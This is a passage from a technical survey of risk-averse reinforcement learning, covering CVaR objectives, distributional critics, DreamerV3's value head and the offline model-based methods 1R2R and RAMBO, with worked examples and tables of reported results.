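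In the landing and pendulum tests, the added noise has a mean of zero, so avoiding it needn't reduce the average return. The tests show which methods find a safe option, but not how well they handle a safe option that lowers the average return.

### More rollouts from the same model

Discarding 95% of rollouts is less wasteful with a learned model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the agent DreamerV2, reports simulating 2,500 rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor. At α = 0.05, the tail would contain 125 of them, and the agent can repeat the simulation as often as needed.

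Using more rollouts reduces sampling noise but not model error. The robot fell in five of its fifty recorded crossings. If its model gives a fall probability of 0.1, the frequency of falls in 2,500 rollouts will have a standard error of 0.006. But the 0.1 estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, because it comes from only fifty real crossings. A million rollouts would reduce the first error to 0.0003 but would not change the second.

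Extra rollouts also don't stop errors from compounding over the steps within each rollout. In *Koopman Dreamer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this compounding by redesigning the part of a Dreamer model that predicts the next state and adding training objectives for predictions over several steps. The success rate in a simulated drone navigation task rose from 53.8% to 73.8%. This is a gain in average performance, and they didn't optimise or measure CVaR.

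Agents that keep their rollouts short for this reason depend on the critic to estimate the return after the last step. If the critic predicts only the mean, the imagined returns leave out the tail of the distribution beyond that point.

### Critics that predict distributions

A distributional critic predicts how likely each return is. Its training rests on a version of the Bellman equation for distributions:

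Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γ · Z(s′, a′).

The ordinary equation averages the values of the next states, whereas this one mixes their return distributions. Suppose a step costs 1 point and γ is 1. With probability 0.9 it leads to a state that always returns 10, and with probability 0.1 to a state that returns −20 or 0 with equal probability. The return is then 9 with probability 0.9, −1 with probability 0.05 and −21 with probability 0.05. The critic represents all three outcomes rather than only their mean, which is 7.

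One way for a network to represent the return distribution is with a categorical head, which assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of returns. After an update, a return usually lies between two grid points, so the algorithm divides its probability between them, giving more to the nearer one. The network then learns to predict these probabilities, as in a classification task.

The division preserves the mean but can distort the tail. On a grid with neighbouring points at 0 and 10, a guaranteed return of 9 becomes 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so CVaR at 0.1 falls from 9 to 0. The grid can also make CVaR too high, because the algorithm moves any return below the lowest point up to that point. On a grid that starts at −20, a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 20.

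A quantile head learns the returns at fixed probability levels. With N outputs, output i estimates the quantile at level τ = (i − 0.5)/N. In the basic version, training raises the output in proportion to τ when a sampled target lies above it and lowers it in proportion to 1 − τ when the target lies below. These changes cancel on average when a fraction τ of the targets lies below the output. CVaR is then the average of the outputs with levels below α.

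A quantile head with too few outputs can miss a rare loss. If a loss of 100 has a probability of 0.01 and the return is otherwise 0, CVaR at 0.05 is −20. A head with 20 outputs has only one below 0.05, at level 0.025. The correct quantile there is 0, so even a perfectly trained head gives a CVaR of 0. With 200 outputs, ten lie below 0.05. Two of these equal −100 and the rest equal 0, so their average is −20, the correct CVaR. An implicit quantile network takes the level τ as an input instead of using a fixed set of levels, so the agent can sample any number of levels between 0 and α and average the predicted quantiles.

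### Choosing actions from a predicted distribution

The simplest rule is to take the action whose predicted return distribution has the highest CVaR. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) do this with a categorical head in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*. They acknowledge that a policy that ignores past rewards can be suboptimal, but they still observed high CVaR in their experiments.

Applying the same α afresh in every state can miss the plan with the best static CVaR, as Gagne and Dayan's tree showed. It doesn't optimise nested CVaR in general either. In the earlier run with two possible losses, a perfect critic gives a CVaR of −1.1 at the start, but the nested value is −2.

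In 2022, Lim and Malik proposed a correction that keeps the critic but changes how the agent chooses actions. The agent keeps a running budget, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, and takes the action whose predicted return distribution has the smallest expected shortfall below that budget. In the tree, an agent that starts with a budget of 1 therefore carries out the planned gamble. Luo and Delage say the guarantee holds only if there is an optimal policy that doesn't depend on past rewards. According to Mead and colleagues, the method performed poorly compared with policy gradients in later tests.

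Moghimi and Ku go further in their static spectral actor-critic and make past rewards an input to both networks. The inputs include the discounted total so far, s, and the current discount factor, c = γᵗ. For CVaR, the score of an action is, up to constants, the mean of

min(G, (q − s)/c),

where G is the remaining return and q is the α-quantile of the return from the start. This is return capping again, except that the cap comes from the critic's prediction for the initial state. The algorithm fixes q, improves the policy, reads off a new q and repeats. For other spectral measures, a weighted combination of several caps takes the place of the single one.

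### Results from offline learning

Moghimi and Ku also tested their method offline. One version builds on TD3BC, a risk-neutral algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so the effect of the new objective, which combines the mean and CVaR, is easy to see. In the table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

| Task | TD3BC: mean | TD3BC: CVaR | Static mean-CVaR version: mean | Static mean-CVaR version: CVaR |
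|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 72 | 37 | 76 | 44 |
| Walker2D | 86 | 70 | 89 | 82 |
| HalfCheetah | 53 | 43 | 53 | 39 |
| Hopper | 68 | 57 | 54 | 43 |

CVaR is at level 0.1 for the simulated HIV treatment and 0.2 for the three simulated robots, which incur random penalties for running too fast or leaning too far. The objective improved the tail in two tasks and made it worse in the other two. Only the HIV result is large compared with the variation between the five seeds. For Hopper, a policy trained without regard to risk had a better worst case than the risk-sensitive one. Moghimi and Ku suggest that the cause is the low quantiles, which the critic estimates from fewer samples, so noise in the estimates can mislead the policy.

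Optimising CVaR alone was also unstable in the portfolio task. On market data from after the training period, it raised the normalised CVaR from 0.8 to 33.2, but with a standard deviation of 40.6 across seeds. On the training data, giving the mean a weight of 20% produced a higher CVaR than ignoring the mean.

Their comparison of static CVaR with risk measures applied afresh in each state is harder to interpret. On the HIV data, two earlier offline methods that apply risk measures in each state, ORAAC (from *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021)) and CODAC, reached a CVaR of only 2 and 11, but they also use different underlying algorithms. In a trading simulation, Moghimi and Ku changed only the treatment of risk, using a spectral measure other than CVaR. The version that applied it in each state was more conservative and had a lower average return.

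*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) concentrates on the actor. Recorded data often contain several ways of doing a task, and a simple policy may blend them into an action that is not in the data. The actor in *RAMAC* is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in several steps, so it can represent separate options. The critic is an implicit quantile network. The training loss has one term that rewards imitation of the recorded actions and another that rewards a high CVaR. The method uses the same α in every state, so the objection from the previous section also applies.

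A toy problem shows what the two terms do. The recorded actions form a safe cluster surrounded by a ring of actions that have a higher average reward but occasionally incur a large penalty. Risk-neutral methods chose many actions on the ring. ORAAC, which adds a learned correction to an imitated action, chose many from the gap between the ring and the cluster, which had almost no data. RAMAC's actor settled on actions near the safe cluster.

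On six datasets from simulated robots, it had the highest mean and the highest CVaR at 0.1 of the seven methods compared. For Hopper with partly expert data, its mean was 1,278 and its CVaR was 801, compared with 714 and 375 for ORAAC. In each of the three tests of how closely actions matched the recorded ones, about 1% of its actions were far from them, compared with 6% to 29% for ORAAC.

The CVaR figures are rough because each method was tested on 50 episodes, and the worst tenth of those is only five. The treatment of risk explains only part of the advantage. FQL, a risk-neutral method with a similarly flexible actor, had a higher CVaR than ORAAC on five of the six datasets. A policy that performs better overall often does better in its worst episodes too.

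The static spectral actor-critic and RAMAC both learn directly from recorded transitions, without a world model. Their critics don't require recorded transitions, so the same updates would work on imagined ones, provided that the agent passes on the whole predicted distribution.

### The value head of DreamerV3

Reading CVaR instead of the mean from DreamerV3's critic would not be enough to make the agent risk-averse, because of the targets used to train the critic. The critic does have a categorical head, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes it as learning to approximate the distribution of returns.

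The agent imagines trajectories of T = 16 states. It reduces the head's prediction for each state to its mean, v, and calculates targets backwards from the end:

- at the last state, R_T = v_T
- before that, R_t = r_t + γ · [(1 − λ) · v_{t+1} + λ · R_{t+1}]

These targets are called λ-returns. The weight λ, typically 0.95, determines how much a target depends on imagined rewards and how much on the critic's own estimates. The formula above omits a factor that stops the sum when an episode ends. It also uses the next state's value, v_{t+1}, where Hafner and colleagues print v_t. The next state's value is the usual choice, and it appears in *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which adopts their critic settings, and in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In every version, both v and the target are single numbers.

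Suppose a rollout is followed by a loss of 100 with probability 0.01, all other rewards are 0, and γ is 1. At the last imagined state, the critic's head can assign a probability of 0.99 to a return of 0 and 0.01 to a return of −100. But the target uses only the mean, so R_T = −1. One step earlier, the target is 0 + 0.05 · (−1) + 0.95 · (−1) = −1, and every earlier target is also −1.

The head at the first state therefore trains on a target of −1 every time. The correct CVaR at 0.01 is −100, but the head gives about −1.2. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) describes the head as having 255 bins. With exponential spacing, the two bins nearest −1 are at about −0.88 and −1.20, and the head divides the probability between them. This encoding is the only source of spread in the prediction, and it is why the CVaR is about −1.2 rather than −1.

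Losses within the rollout reach the targets in weakened form. If the same loss can occur ten steps after the first state, the reward at that step has a weight of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, and the remaining weight goes to the critic's estimates along the way. If nothing signals the loss in advance, these estimates are −1. The target is then about −60.3 if the loss occurs and −0.4 if it doesn't. The mean is still −1, but CVaR at 0.01 is −60.3 instead of −100. The critic also trains on the later states of each rollout. If one of these is ten steps before the possible loss but near the end of the rollout, the loss lies beyond the end and the target is −1 again. The head learns a mixture of these cases.

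This is not a flaw in DreamerV3 as a risk-neutral agent, because the mean is correct throughout. Hafner and colleagues chose the categorical head so that the size of the training gradient doesn't depend on the size of the return, which keeps learning stable when returns differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. They also train the critic on recorded sequences, with a smaller weight, but those targets start from the same kind of single-number estimate.

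A distributional version would use the head's whole predicted distribution at the end of the rollout. The simplest way is to draw one return from it for each rollout, so that about one target in a hundred would be −100. Using λ to average estimates from several points along the rollout would narrow the spread, so the agent should instead pick one point at random, with probabilities given by λ, and draw the return there.

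Recent agents in the Dreamer family have kept the original critic while changing other parts. DyMoDreamer and Koopman Dreamer changed the world model. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts how much of each imagined trajectory enters the target before the critic's estimate replaces the rest. By the calculation above, switching to the critic's estimate earlier removes more of the tail, so an earlier switch that keeps model errors out of the targets can also remove a hazard that the model predicts correctly.

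Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, changed the imagined trajectories themselves. ProbDreamer follows several possible futures in parallel in a game where it must escape three pursuers. With two parallel futures, it scored 4.5% better than the baseline on average, and its returns had 28% less variance. However, it does not optimise a risk measure. The full version keeps the futures with the highest predicted value and the greatest uncertainty, which is the reverse of what a cautious agent would do. It scored far worse, at about −27 and −54 compared with −9 for the baseline. Wong attributes this to the critic overrating unrealistic futures early in training, which the agent then selected.

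### Uncertain returns and uncertain values

The value of a policy is its mean return, and an agent with limited data can be uncertain about that mean. Even a correct distribution of returns doesn't measure this uncertainty. It differs from the distribution of value estimates, although a network can represent both with the same kind of head.

Suppose that crossing the ice returns 12 if the robot stays upright and −20 if it falls, and that the agent has ten equally plausible models. In one case, the probability of a fall is 0.1 under every model. In the other, it is 0 under nine models and 1 under the tenth. If the agent pools the models' rollouts, both cases give a return of −20 with probability 0.1 and 12 with probability 0.9, so CVaR at 0.1 is −20 in both.

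The value estimates differ between the two cases. In the first, every model gives a value of 8.8, so the CVaR of the estimates is also 8.8. In the second, nine models give 12 and one gives −20, so the CVaR of the estimates at level 0.1 is −20. A single test crossing would remove the uncertainty in the second case, but more crossings would teach the robot nothing new in the first, because it already knows the odds.

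An agent that takes CVaR over value estimates is therefore cautious about what it doesn't know but ignores the risk of bad luck when the odds are known, so it would accept the first gamble at its average value. An agent with a distributional critic trained on one model accounts for bad luck but treats the model's probabilities as exact, whether they come from ten crossings or ten thousand.

Keramati and colleagues adjust the distribution of returns for scarce data by lowering its cumulative probabilities by c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and c is a constant. This moves probability from the lowest returns to the highest possible one. With c = 1 and n = 25, the shift is 0.2. On the icy path, this removes the two worst runs and raises CVaR at 0.2 from −8 to 9.5. After 2,500 tries, the shift is 0.02 and CVaR is −5.1.

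This optimism is meant to make the agent try actions it knows little about. In simulations that included diabetes and HIV treatment, agents using it found good CVaR policies faster than agents using simpler exploration methods. Keramati and colleagues recommend it only where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. An agent that must learn from a fixed dataset can't try anything out, so it would need the opposite shift, which moves probability from the highest returns to the lowest possible one. This would make an action look worse the less data the agent has on it.

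## Sampling the model's worst next states in offline learning

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset has to avoid both actions with risky outcomes and actions that the dataset hardly covers. Earlier risk-sensitive offline methods used a separate technique for each. In 1R2R, Rigter and colleagues address both with a single change to the rollouts. At each imagined step, the agent draws several possible next states from its learned model and favours the ones with the lowest value. The critic predicts a single number rather than a distribution of returns. They presented 1R2R at NeurIPS in 2023 as the first model-based algorithm for risk-averse offline learning.

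### One step of a rollout

The agent first trains seven neural networks on the dataset and keeps the five that perform best on 1,000 held-out transitions. For any state and action, each network outputs a normal (Gaussian) distribution over the next state and reward. The agent then generates rollouts of one or five steps. Each step has five parts:

1. Start from a state in the dataset, or from the state where the previous step ended, and let the current policy choose an action.
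2. Draw m candidate next states, each from a randomly chosen network. The standard setting is m = 10.
3. Rank the candidates by the critic's current estimate of their value.
4. Replace their equal probabilities with the worst case in the risk envelope of CVaR, where no candidate may have a probability above 1/(αm).
5. Draw one candidate with the new probabilities and store the transition to it.

The policy and critic then train on batches of 256 transitions, half from this store and half from the real dataset, using unmodified soft actor-critic, a standard risk-neutral method. Low-value next states are over-represented in the store, so the average that the critic learns from it approximates the CVaR of the next state's value. Because 1R2R over-samples these states at every step, it optimises nested risk.

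The policy update itself does not account for risk, and Rigter and colleagues say only that this worked well in practice. Luo and Delage have since given it some theoretical support by proving that an ordinary policy update converges to the best policy for nested risk if it uses risk-sensitive values instead of the usual ones. Their proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, small update steps and exact values, so it doesn't extend to a neural critic that is still learning.

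### Ten candidates at different risk levels

Suppose the ten candidates have the same values as the ten returns on the icy path: −20, 4, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 and 15. α determines which candidates the agent can draw.

| α | Candidates in the draw | Probability of each | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.9 | the nine lowest | 0.11 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | the five lowest | 0.20 | 2.8 |
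| 0.1 | the lowest | 1 | −20 |

With ten candidates, lowering α below 0.1 has no further effect, because the lowest candidate already has a probability of 1.

A small set of candidates also makes the agent slightly less cautious than exact CVaR would. For a normal distribution, CVaR at 0.1 lies 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, but the lowest of ten draws lies only 1.54 below it on average. With 50 candidates, the average of the lowest five is 1.71 below. But when Rigter and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 50 on six datasets from a simulated walking robot, CVaR rose on two and fell on four.

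The ranking depends on the critic's accuracy, so a fall won't rank last if the critic hasn't yet learned that a fallen robot has low value. The published algorithm also ranks candidates by the value of the next state alone, because it assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If a collision reduces the reward by 50 points but leaves the robot able to carry on, the states with and without the collision have the same value, and the ranking can't separate them. Adding the predicted reward to the discounted value before ranking would fix this.

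The Wang measure is a softer alternative under which any of the ten candidates can still be sampled. At the paper's most cautious setting, η = 0.75, the lowest-valued candidate has a probability of about 30% and the highest about 2%.

### What happens to a rare hazard

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.001 to the robot sliding into a canal, and no other next state has a lower value. At α = 0.1, the agent stores a slide whenever at least one of its ten candidates is a slide, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Slides are therefore about ten times as frequent in the stored transitions as in the model's predictions, the most that the cap of 1/α allows. They make up 0.2% of the stored transitions at α = 0.5 and only 0.11% at α = 0.9.

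Drawing more candidates doesn't change these rates. With 50 candidates and α = 0.1, a slide is among them 4.9% of the time, but each of the lowest five is then chosen with probability 0.2, so a slide is still chosen about 1% of the time.

Half of each batch is real data, which weakens the effect. If slides make up 1% of the generated transitions from that state and action but only 0.1% of the recorded ones, they make up 0.55% of the transitions the critic trains on. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that using real data departs from the exact equation for nested risk. However, when they trained on generated transitions alone, CVaR fell on all six walking-robot datasets, in one case from 46.0 to 1.8. They think the real data help to offset errors in the model.

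If the model gives the slide a probability of zero, the slide is never among the candidates. A normal distribution never assigns exactly zero, but it can assign a probability so small that the effect is the same. Suppose the networks predict the robot's position with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and the canal is a metre away. The slide is then 20 standard deviations from the mean, and no feasible number of rollouts would produce it.

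The ensemble doesn't solve this problem, because five networks trained on the same safe crossings will all predict that the crossing is safe. An agent could guard against the missing hazard by planning for a credal set, the set of all distributions plausible given the data, but 1R2R samples only from the fitted networks.

### One penalty for noise and disagreement

Disagreement between the networks does help where data are scarce. For normal distributions, where the two variances add, Rigter and colleagues derive a formula for the penalty. Let σ_A be the standard deviation that each network predicts for a one-dimensional next state, and σ_E the standard deviation of the networks' means. If the value changes by K points per unit of the next state, then

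CVaR = V(μ) − c(α) · |K| · √(σ_A² + σ_E²), with c(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α.

Here V(μ) is the value at the average predicted state, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(α) is its α-quantile. The factor c is 1.755 at α = 0.1, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 0.20 at α = 0.9. For K = 1 and α = 0.1, the penalties are:

| Noise σ_A | Disagreement σ_E | Combined spread | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
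| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Because the variances add under the square root, the larger source dominates. A disagreement of 1 subtracts 1.8 points in an environment without noise, but less than a further 0.3 points when the noise is already 3. Moderate ignorance therefore has little effect on the agent's choices in a noisy environment.

A one-step problem in the paper shows both effects. The agent chooses an action between fixed limits, and the reward equals the next state. An agent that maximises the mean chooses action 1, which lies outside the data and looks good only because the model extrapolates. Among the actions in the data, 0.4 has the highest mean, but its outcomes vary widely. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.1 chooses −0.35, which is well within the data and has a more predictable outcome.

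The formula assumes that the networks' means follow a bell curve, but with only five networks, one may be an outlier. Suppose four networks predict a safe crossing and the fifth predicts a certain fall. An unweighted draw gives a fall 20% of the time. At α = 0.1, the agent stores a fall whenever at least one of the ten candidates comes from the fifth network, which happens 89% of the time. This drops to about 40% at α = 0.5 and 22% at α = 0.9. At a low α, one badly trained network can therefore rule out a good action almost on its own.

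### Results on currency exchange and HIV treatment

The main comparisons are with ORAAC and CODAC, which both have distributional critics. ORAAC stays near the data through imitation. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) introduced CODAC, which lowers the predicted returns of actions that are not in the data. CODAC did better than ORAAC in that paper's own experiments, which included a risky navigation task for a robot.

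Rigter and colleagues tested all three on two problems with a lot of randomness. In the first, the agent has to convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and drifts towards 1.5, so waiting gets a better rate on average. But the rate also fluctuates, and an agent that waits too long may have to convert everything at a bad rate. The dataset comes from a policy that acts at random. In the second problem, the agent chooses doses of two HIV drugs every 20 days for 1,000 simulated days, while the drugs' effectiveness varies randomly. Its dataset contains all of another agent's experience from training until it reached about 40% of expert performance.

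The table gives averages over five seeds, with static CVaR at level 0.1. A score of 0 matches a random policy and a score of 100 matches an expert. RAMBO, an earlier method by the same group, makes the learned model itself pessimistic.

| Method | Currency: CVaR | Currency: mean | HIV: CVaR | HIV: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk-averse sampling | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
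| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| ORAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

On the currency problem, risk-averse sampling lowers average return by 21 points and raises CVaR by 33, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds. CODAC does slightly better in the tail and slightly worse on average. Replacing the ensemble with a single network hardly changes the results, so most of the benefit here comes from caution about the exchange rate rather than about the model.

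RAMBO's result fits this explanation. Rigter points out in his thesis that robust methods that maximise the mean under the worst plausible model are risk-neutral towards randomness in the environment. RAMBO is one of these methods, and its scores are almost the same as those of 1R2R without risk-averse sampling, with a high average and a long tail of poor results.

The HIV results need a different explanation, because risk-averse sampling improved the mean as well as CVaR. Without it, training became unstable in some runs, so the CVaR of 41.2 averages good runs with failed ones and has a standard deviation of 21.9 across seeds. RAMBO, which has no tail objective, scored within two points of 1R2R on both measures. The experiment therefore shows that protection against model errors matters, but gives little evidence that optimising the tail helps further. Rigter and colleagues suggest that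 CODAC and ORAAC did badly because an accurate return distribution is hard to learn from a fixed, very noisy dataset.

### Results on simulated robots

Rigter and colleagues also tested on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots. Because these environments have no randomness, the team chose the settings that gave the best average return, and risk aversion served only to keep the policy close to the data. Without it, the value estimates diverged in at least one run on several datasets, including the ones collected by a random policy on Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Walker2D (a two-legged one), and the score on another Hopper dataset fell from 92.9 to 55.3. Training with a single network also diverged on both random datasets.

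On nine of the twelve datasets, the best α was 0.9, a surprisingly mild setting that removes only the highest-ranked of the ten candidates. A policy exploits its model by seeking out states with inflated values, so removing the top candidate may interrupt this.

One test added randomness by pushing Hopper and Walker2D with a force that varied like gusts of wind, at a moderate and a high strength. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, and "medium-replay" data come from the training of that policy. Across these eight datasets, 1R2R had an average CVaR of 37.0, compared with 33.4 for CODAC and 34.2 for CQL, a risk-neutral method that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. The lead is modest, and 1R2R had the highest score on only three of the eight. The scores are also noisy because each CVaR estimate uses only the worst two of 20 episodes, though the estimates are averaged over ten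 evaluations and five seeds.

"Medium-expert" data mix runs of the half-trained policy with runs of an expert. On the four datasets of this kind, 1R2R averaged 36.6, compared with 58.9 for CQL and 58.5 for TD3BC, the risk-neutral algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions. The worst case was Walker2D with strong gusts:

| Walker2D, strong gusts, medium-expert data | CVaR at 0.1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
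| 1R2R with CVaR | 10.8 | 49.9 |
| CODAC | 26.7 | 79.5 |
| CQL | 55.5 | 104.3 |
| TD3BC | 60.2 | 107.0 |

The risk-neutral methods scored higher both on average and in the tail, so 1R2R's lower scores were not the result of giving up good outcomes for safety. Rigter and colleagues note that model-based methods often struggle with data that mix several behaviours. An algorithm that imitates an expert can also learn to balance as the expert does without modelling a fall.

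### Gaussian predictions

Rigter and colleagues identify the normal distribution as a limitation, because it has only one peak. Suppose that after a step, a robot has a 0.9 probability of being upright, at a height of 1 metre, and a 0.1 probability of being on the ground, at a height of 0. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Only about one draw in 740 has a height of 0 or less, although the robot falls one time in ten. The lowest of ten draws is 0.44 metres on average, so the agent trains on half-fallen states that never occur. An ensemble doesn't add a second peak, because every network fits the same average.

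Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that ensembles predicted too wide a spread of next states in Hopper. Too many of the true next states lay near the middle of the predicted distributions. The paper suggests that each network already had about the right variance, and that pooling the networks added the variance of their means. The sum under the square root in the formula for 1R2R has the same structure, so 1R2R may count part of the model error twice, once in each network's own variance and again in σ_E.

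As an alternative, they trained a single autoregressive model, which predicts the next state one part at a time, using earlier parts as inputs for later ones. They used both kinds of model in MOPO, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward. With the autoregressive model, MOPO's average scores were 67, 71 and 64 on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, compared with 14, 29 and 32 with the ensemble. The two scored equally on the random dataset.

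These results come from three seeds on one robot without random disturbances. Over ten steps, the autoregressive model was more accurate than the ensemble on two of the four datasets and less accurate on the other two, so its advantage may not carry over to longer rollouts. The tested version used one normal distribution for each part of the state, so its prediction for the robot's height would still have a single peak if it predicted height first.

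### Nested training and static evaluation

1R2R trains on nested risk, but its experiments measure static CVaR. Rigter and colleagues chose nested risk because it discourages the policy from leaving the region the data covers at any step, and because it works with short rollouts. Optimising static CVaR would probably require reweighting complete trajectories, over which model errors build up. They concede that nested risk can be too conservative and that its value is hard to interpret or measure.

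The α used in training therefore differs from the α used in the results. The candidate values at each step were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the selected values were 0.5 for the currency problem and 0.7 for HIV treatment, both with one-step rollouts. Even 0.7 can imply great caution over a whole treatment. Over the 50 steps of the HIV problem, nested CVaR at 0.7 can multiply the probability of a trajectory by up to (1/0.7)⁵⁰, or about 56 million, compared with 10 for static CVaR at 0.1. The real data in each batch reduce this effect in practice.

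Luo and Delage found something similar with their own algorithm for nested CVaR. They tried the same three values in the lunar landing and pendulum tasks and settled on 0.9. Smaller values performed worse, which they tentatively attribute to uncertain value estimates during learning and to too little exploration. Only the first could affect an agent that learns offline.

### Separate control and tuning

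A single α also sets the penalty for both kinds of uncertainty. If an action has a noise of 3 and a true model uncertainty of 4, but the ensemble shows a disagreement of only 2, the penalty at α = 0.1 is 6.3 instead of 8.8. Lowering α to about 0.02 would bring it back to about 8.8, but would also raise the penalty for a thoroughly tested action with the same noise from 5.3 to 7.3. As a remedy, Rigter and colleagues propose composite risk measures, which apply one level of caution to the choice of model and another to the outcomes within each model.

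The way they chose the settings is a more practical obstacle. For each dataset, they tried six combinations of rollout length and α in the real environment and kept the best one. They also tuned the other methods on the real environment, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but someone who has only a dataset couldn't repeat the procedure. In the HIV problem, evaluating one setting takes 10,000 simulated courses of treatment (200 episodes at each of ten points in training, for five seeds), which would be impossible in a hospital. Picking the best of six noisy results also favours lucky settings, unless the final scores come from fresh runs.

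### Later comparisons

These scores are several years old, and newer methods have surpassed some of them, but later comparisons leave it unclear how 1R2R's tail performance ranks today. Moghimi and Ku built an HIV dataset by the same recipe. TD3BC's CVaR of 37 there is close to the 35.8 that Rigter and colleagues measured, which suggests that the two scales are similar. If so, the static method's CVaR of 44 is below 1R2R's 53.9, although its mean is slightly higher. But Moghimi and Ku did not run 1R2R, and CODAC's CVaR in their tests was less than half its earlier value, so scores for the same method can differ considerably between papers.

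Fukazawa and colleagues did not include 1R2R among the methods that they compared with RAMAC.

*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) directly compares 1R2R with L-MAP, a planner that groups actions into short sequences and searches over these with a learned model. On the currency problem, L-MAP averaged 107, compared with 79 for 1R2R and 94 for CQL. But L-MAP aims for the highest average return, whereas 1R2R deliberately gives up some of it to reduce risk. Without risk-averse sampling, 1R2R scored 99.7 in the original experiments, so most of the gap between 79 and 107 comes from its risk aversion.

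## Making the learned model itself pessimistic

1R2R leaves the fitted model as it is and draws its worst next states more often. Other methods change the model, or the choice among several models, so that the predicted outcomes are worse. In principle, this could produce bad outcomes that the fitted model rules out, depending on what limits the changes.

### A game between policy and model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, treat offline learning as a game. The policy raises the mean return and the model lowers it, but the model has to stay close to the data:

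max over π of min over T of V(π, T), subject to E_D[ TV(T_fit, T)² ] ≤ ξ.

V(π, T) is the mean return of policy π under model T, and T_fit is the maximum-likelihood model. TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. E_D averages over the recorded states and actions, so the constraint doesn't restrict the model elsewhere. If the true environment meets the constraint, a policy's worst-case value can't exceed its true mean return.

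RAMBO approximates this game by alternating 1,000 updates to the policy with 1,000 updates to the model. The model's updates use the gradient

∇V = E[ (r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a)) · ∇log T(s′, r | s, a) ],

where Q(s, a) is the mean return after taking action a in state s, and E averages over transitions that the current policy and model generate. This is a policy gradient with the model in place of the policy. For the earlier crossing, which returns 12 or, if the robot falls, −20, a fall probability of 0.1 gives a mean of 8.8. The term in brackets is then −28.8 for a fall and 3.2 otherwise. A step against the gradient makes falls more likely.

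Without a restraint, such steps would eventually make every crossing end in a fall. RAMBO therefore adds the usual maximum-likelihood loss:

loss = λ · V − E_D[ log T(s′, r | s, a) ].

The weight λ is only 0.0003 in the main experiments. In a toy problem with a larger λ, the recorded actions lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and higher states earn higher rewards. An ordinary model extrapolates beyond that range, and the agent picks an action near 1. RAMBO's model still fits the data but predicts low states for actions outside that range, so the agent picks 0.3. No data support these low predictions, which serve only to keep the agent within the range of recorded actions.

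This kind of objective is neutral towards the environment's randomness. Rigter considers it natural when an agent repeats a task many times and luck averages out.

### What the likelihood term allows

A simplified case shows which hazards this adversary can add. Suppose the model is a table, the crossing takes one step, and no recorded crossing ended in a fall. If the model gives a fall probability p, the part of the loss that depends on this action is

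λ · d · (12 − 32p) − w · log(1 − p),

where d is the action's share of the generated transitions and w its share of the recorded ones. Raising p above zero lowers the loss only if d is more than about 104 times w. Below that, the fall keeps a probability of exactly zero. At 208 times, p is 0.5, and for an action that is absent from the data, p is 1. The size of the dataset makes no difference, because w is only a share.

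The original constraint would be more useful here because it gives the missing fall some probability. With squared total variation distance as the penalty and d equal to w, the loss is lowest at p = 0.0048. Rigter and colleagues replaced the distance with the likelihood to keep the algorithm simple, which in this example removes the hazard again. The real algorithm also rescales the value term and uses networks that predict normal distributions. Its adversary can shift the average next state towards lower values, but it can't add a separate, rare accident to a single network's prediction.

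On twelve standard datasets from simulated robots, RAMBO's scores totaled 826, compared with 694 without the adversarial updates. However, these scores use the best of three settings for each dataset, and on four datasets the best setting had λ = 0. When Rigter and colleagues instead chose the settings offline, by looking for low and stable value estimates, the total was still 786.

RAMBO did much worse on six maze tasks, scoring a total of 67 compared with 378 for the best model-free method. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may be too aggressive in mazes and run into walls. If so, training RAMBO's model to be pessimistic did not protect against this ordinary hazard.

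### Drawing models from a belief

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, start from a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible models. At every step, the agent draws N models, calculates the mean value of the next state under each, and uses the k-th lowest:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[ k-th lowest of the N values E_T[Q(s′, a′)] ].

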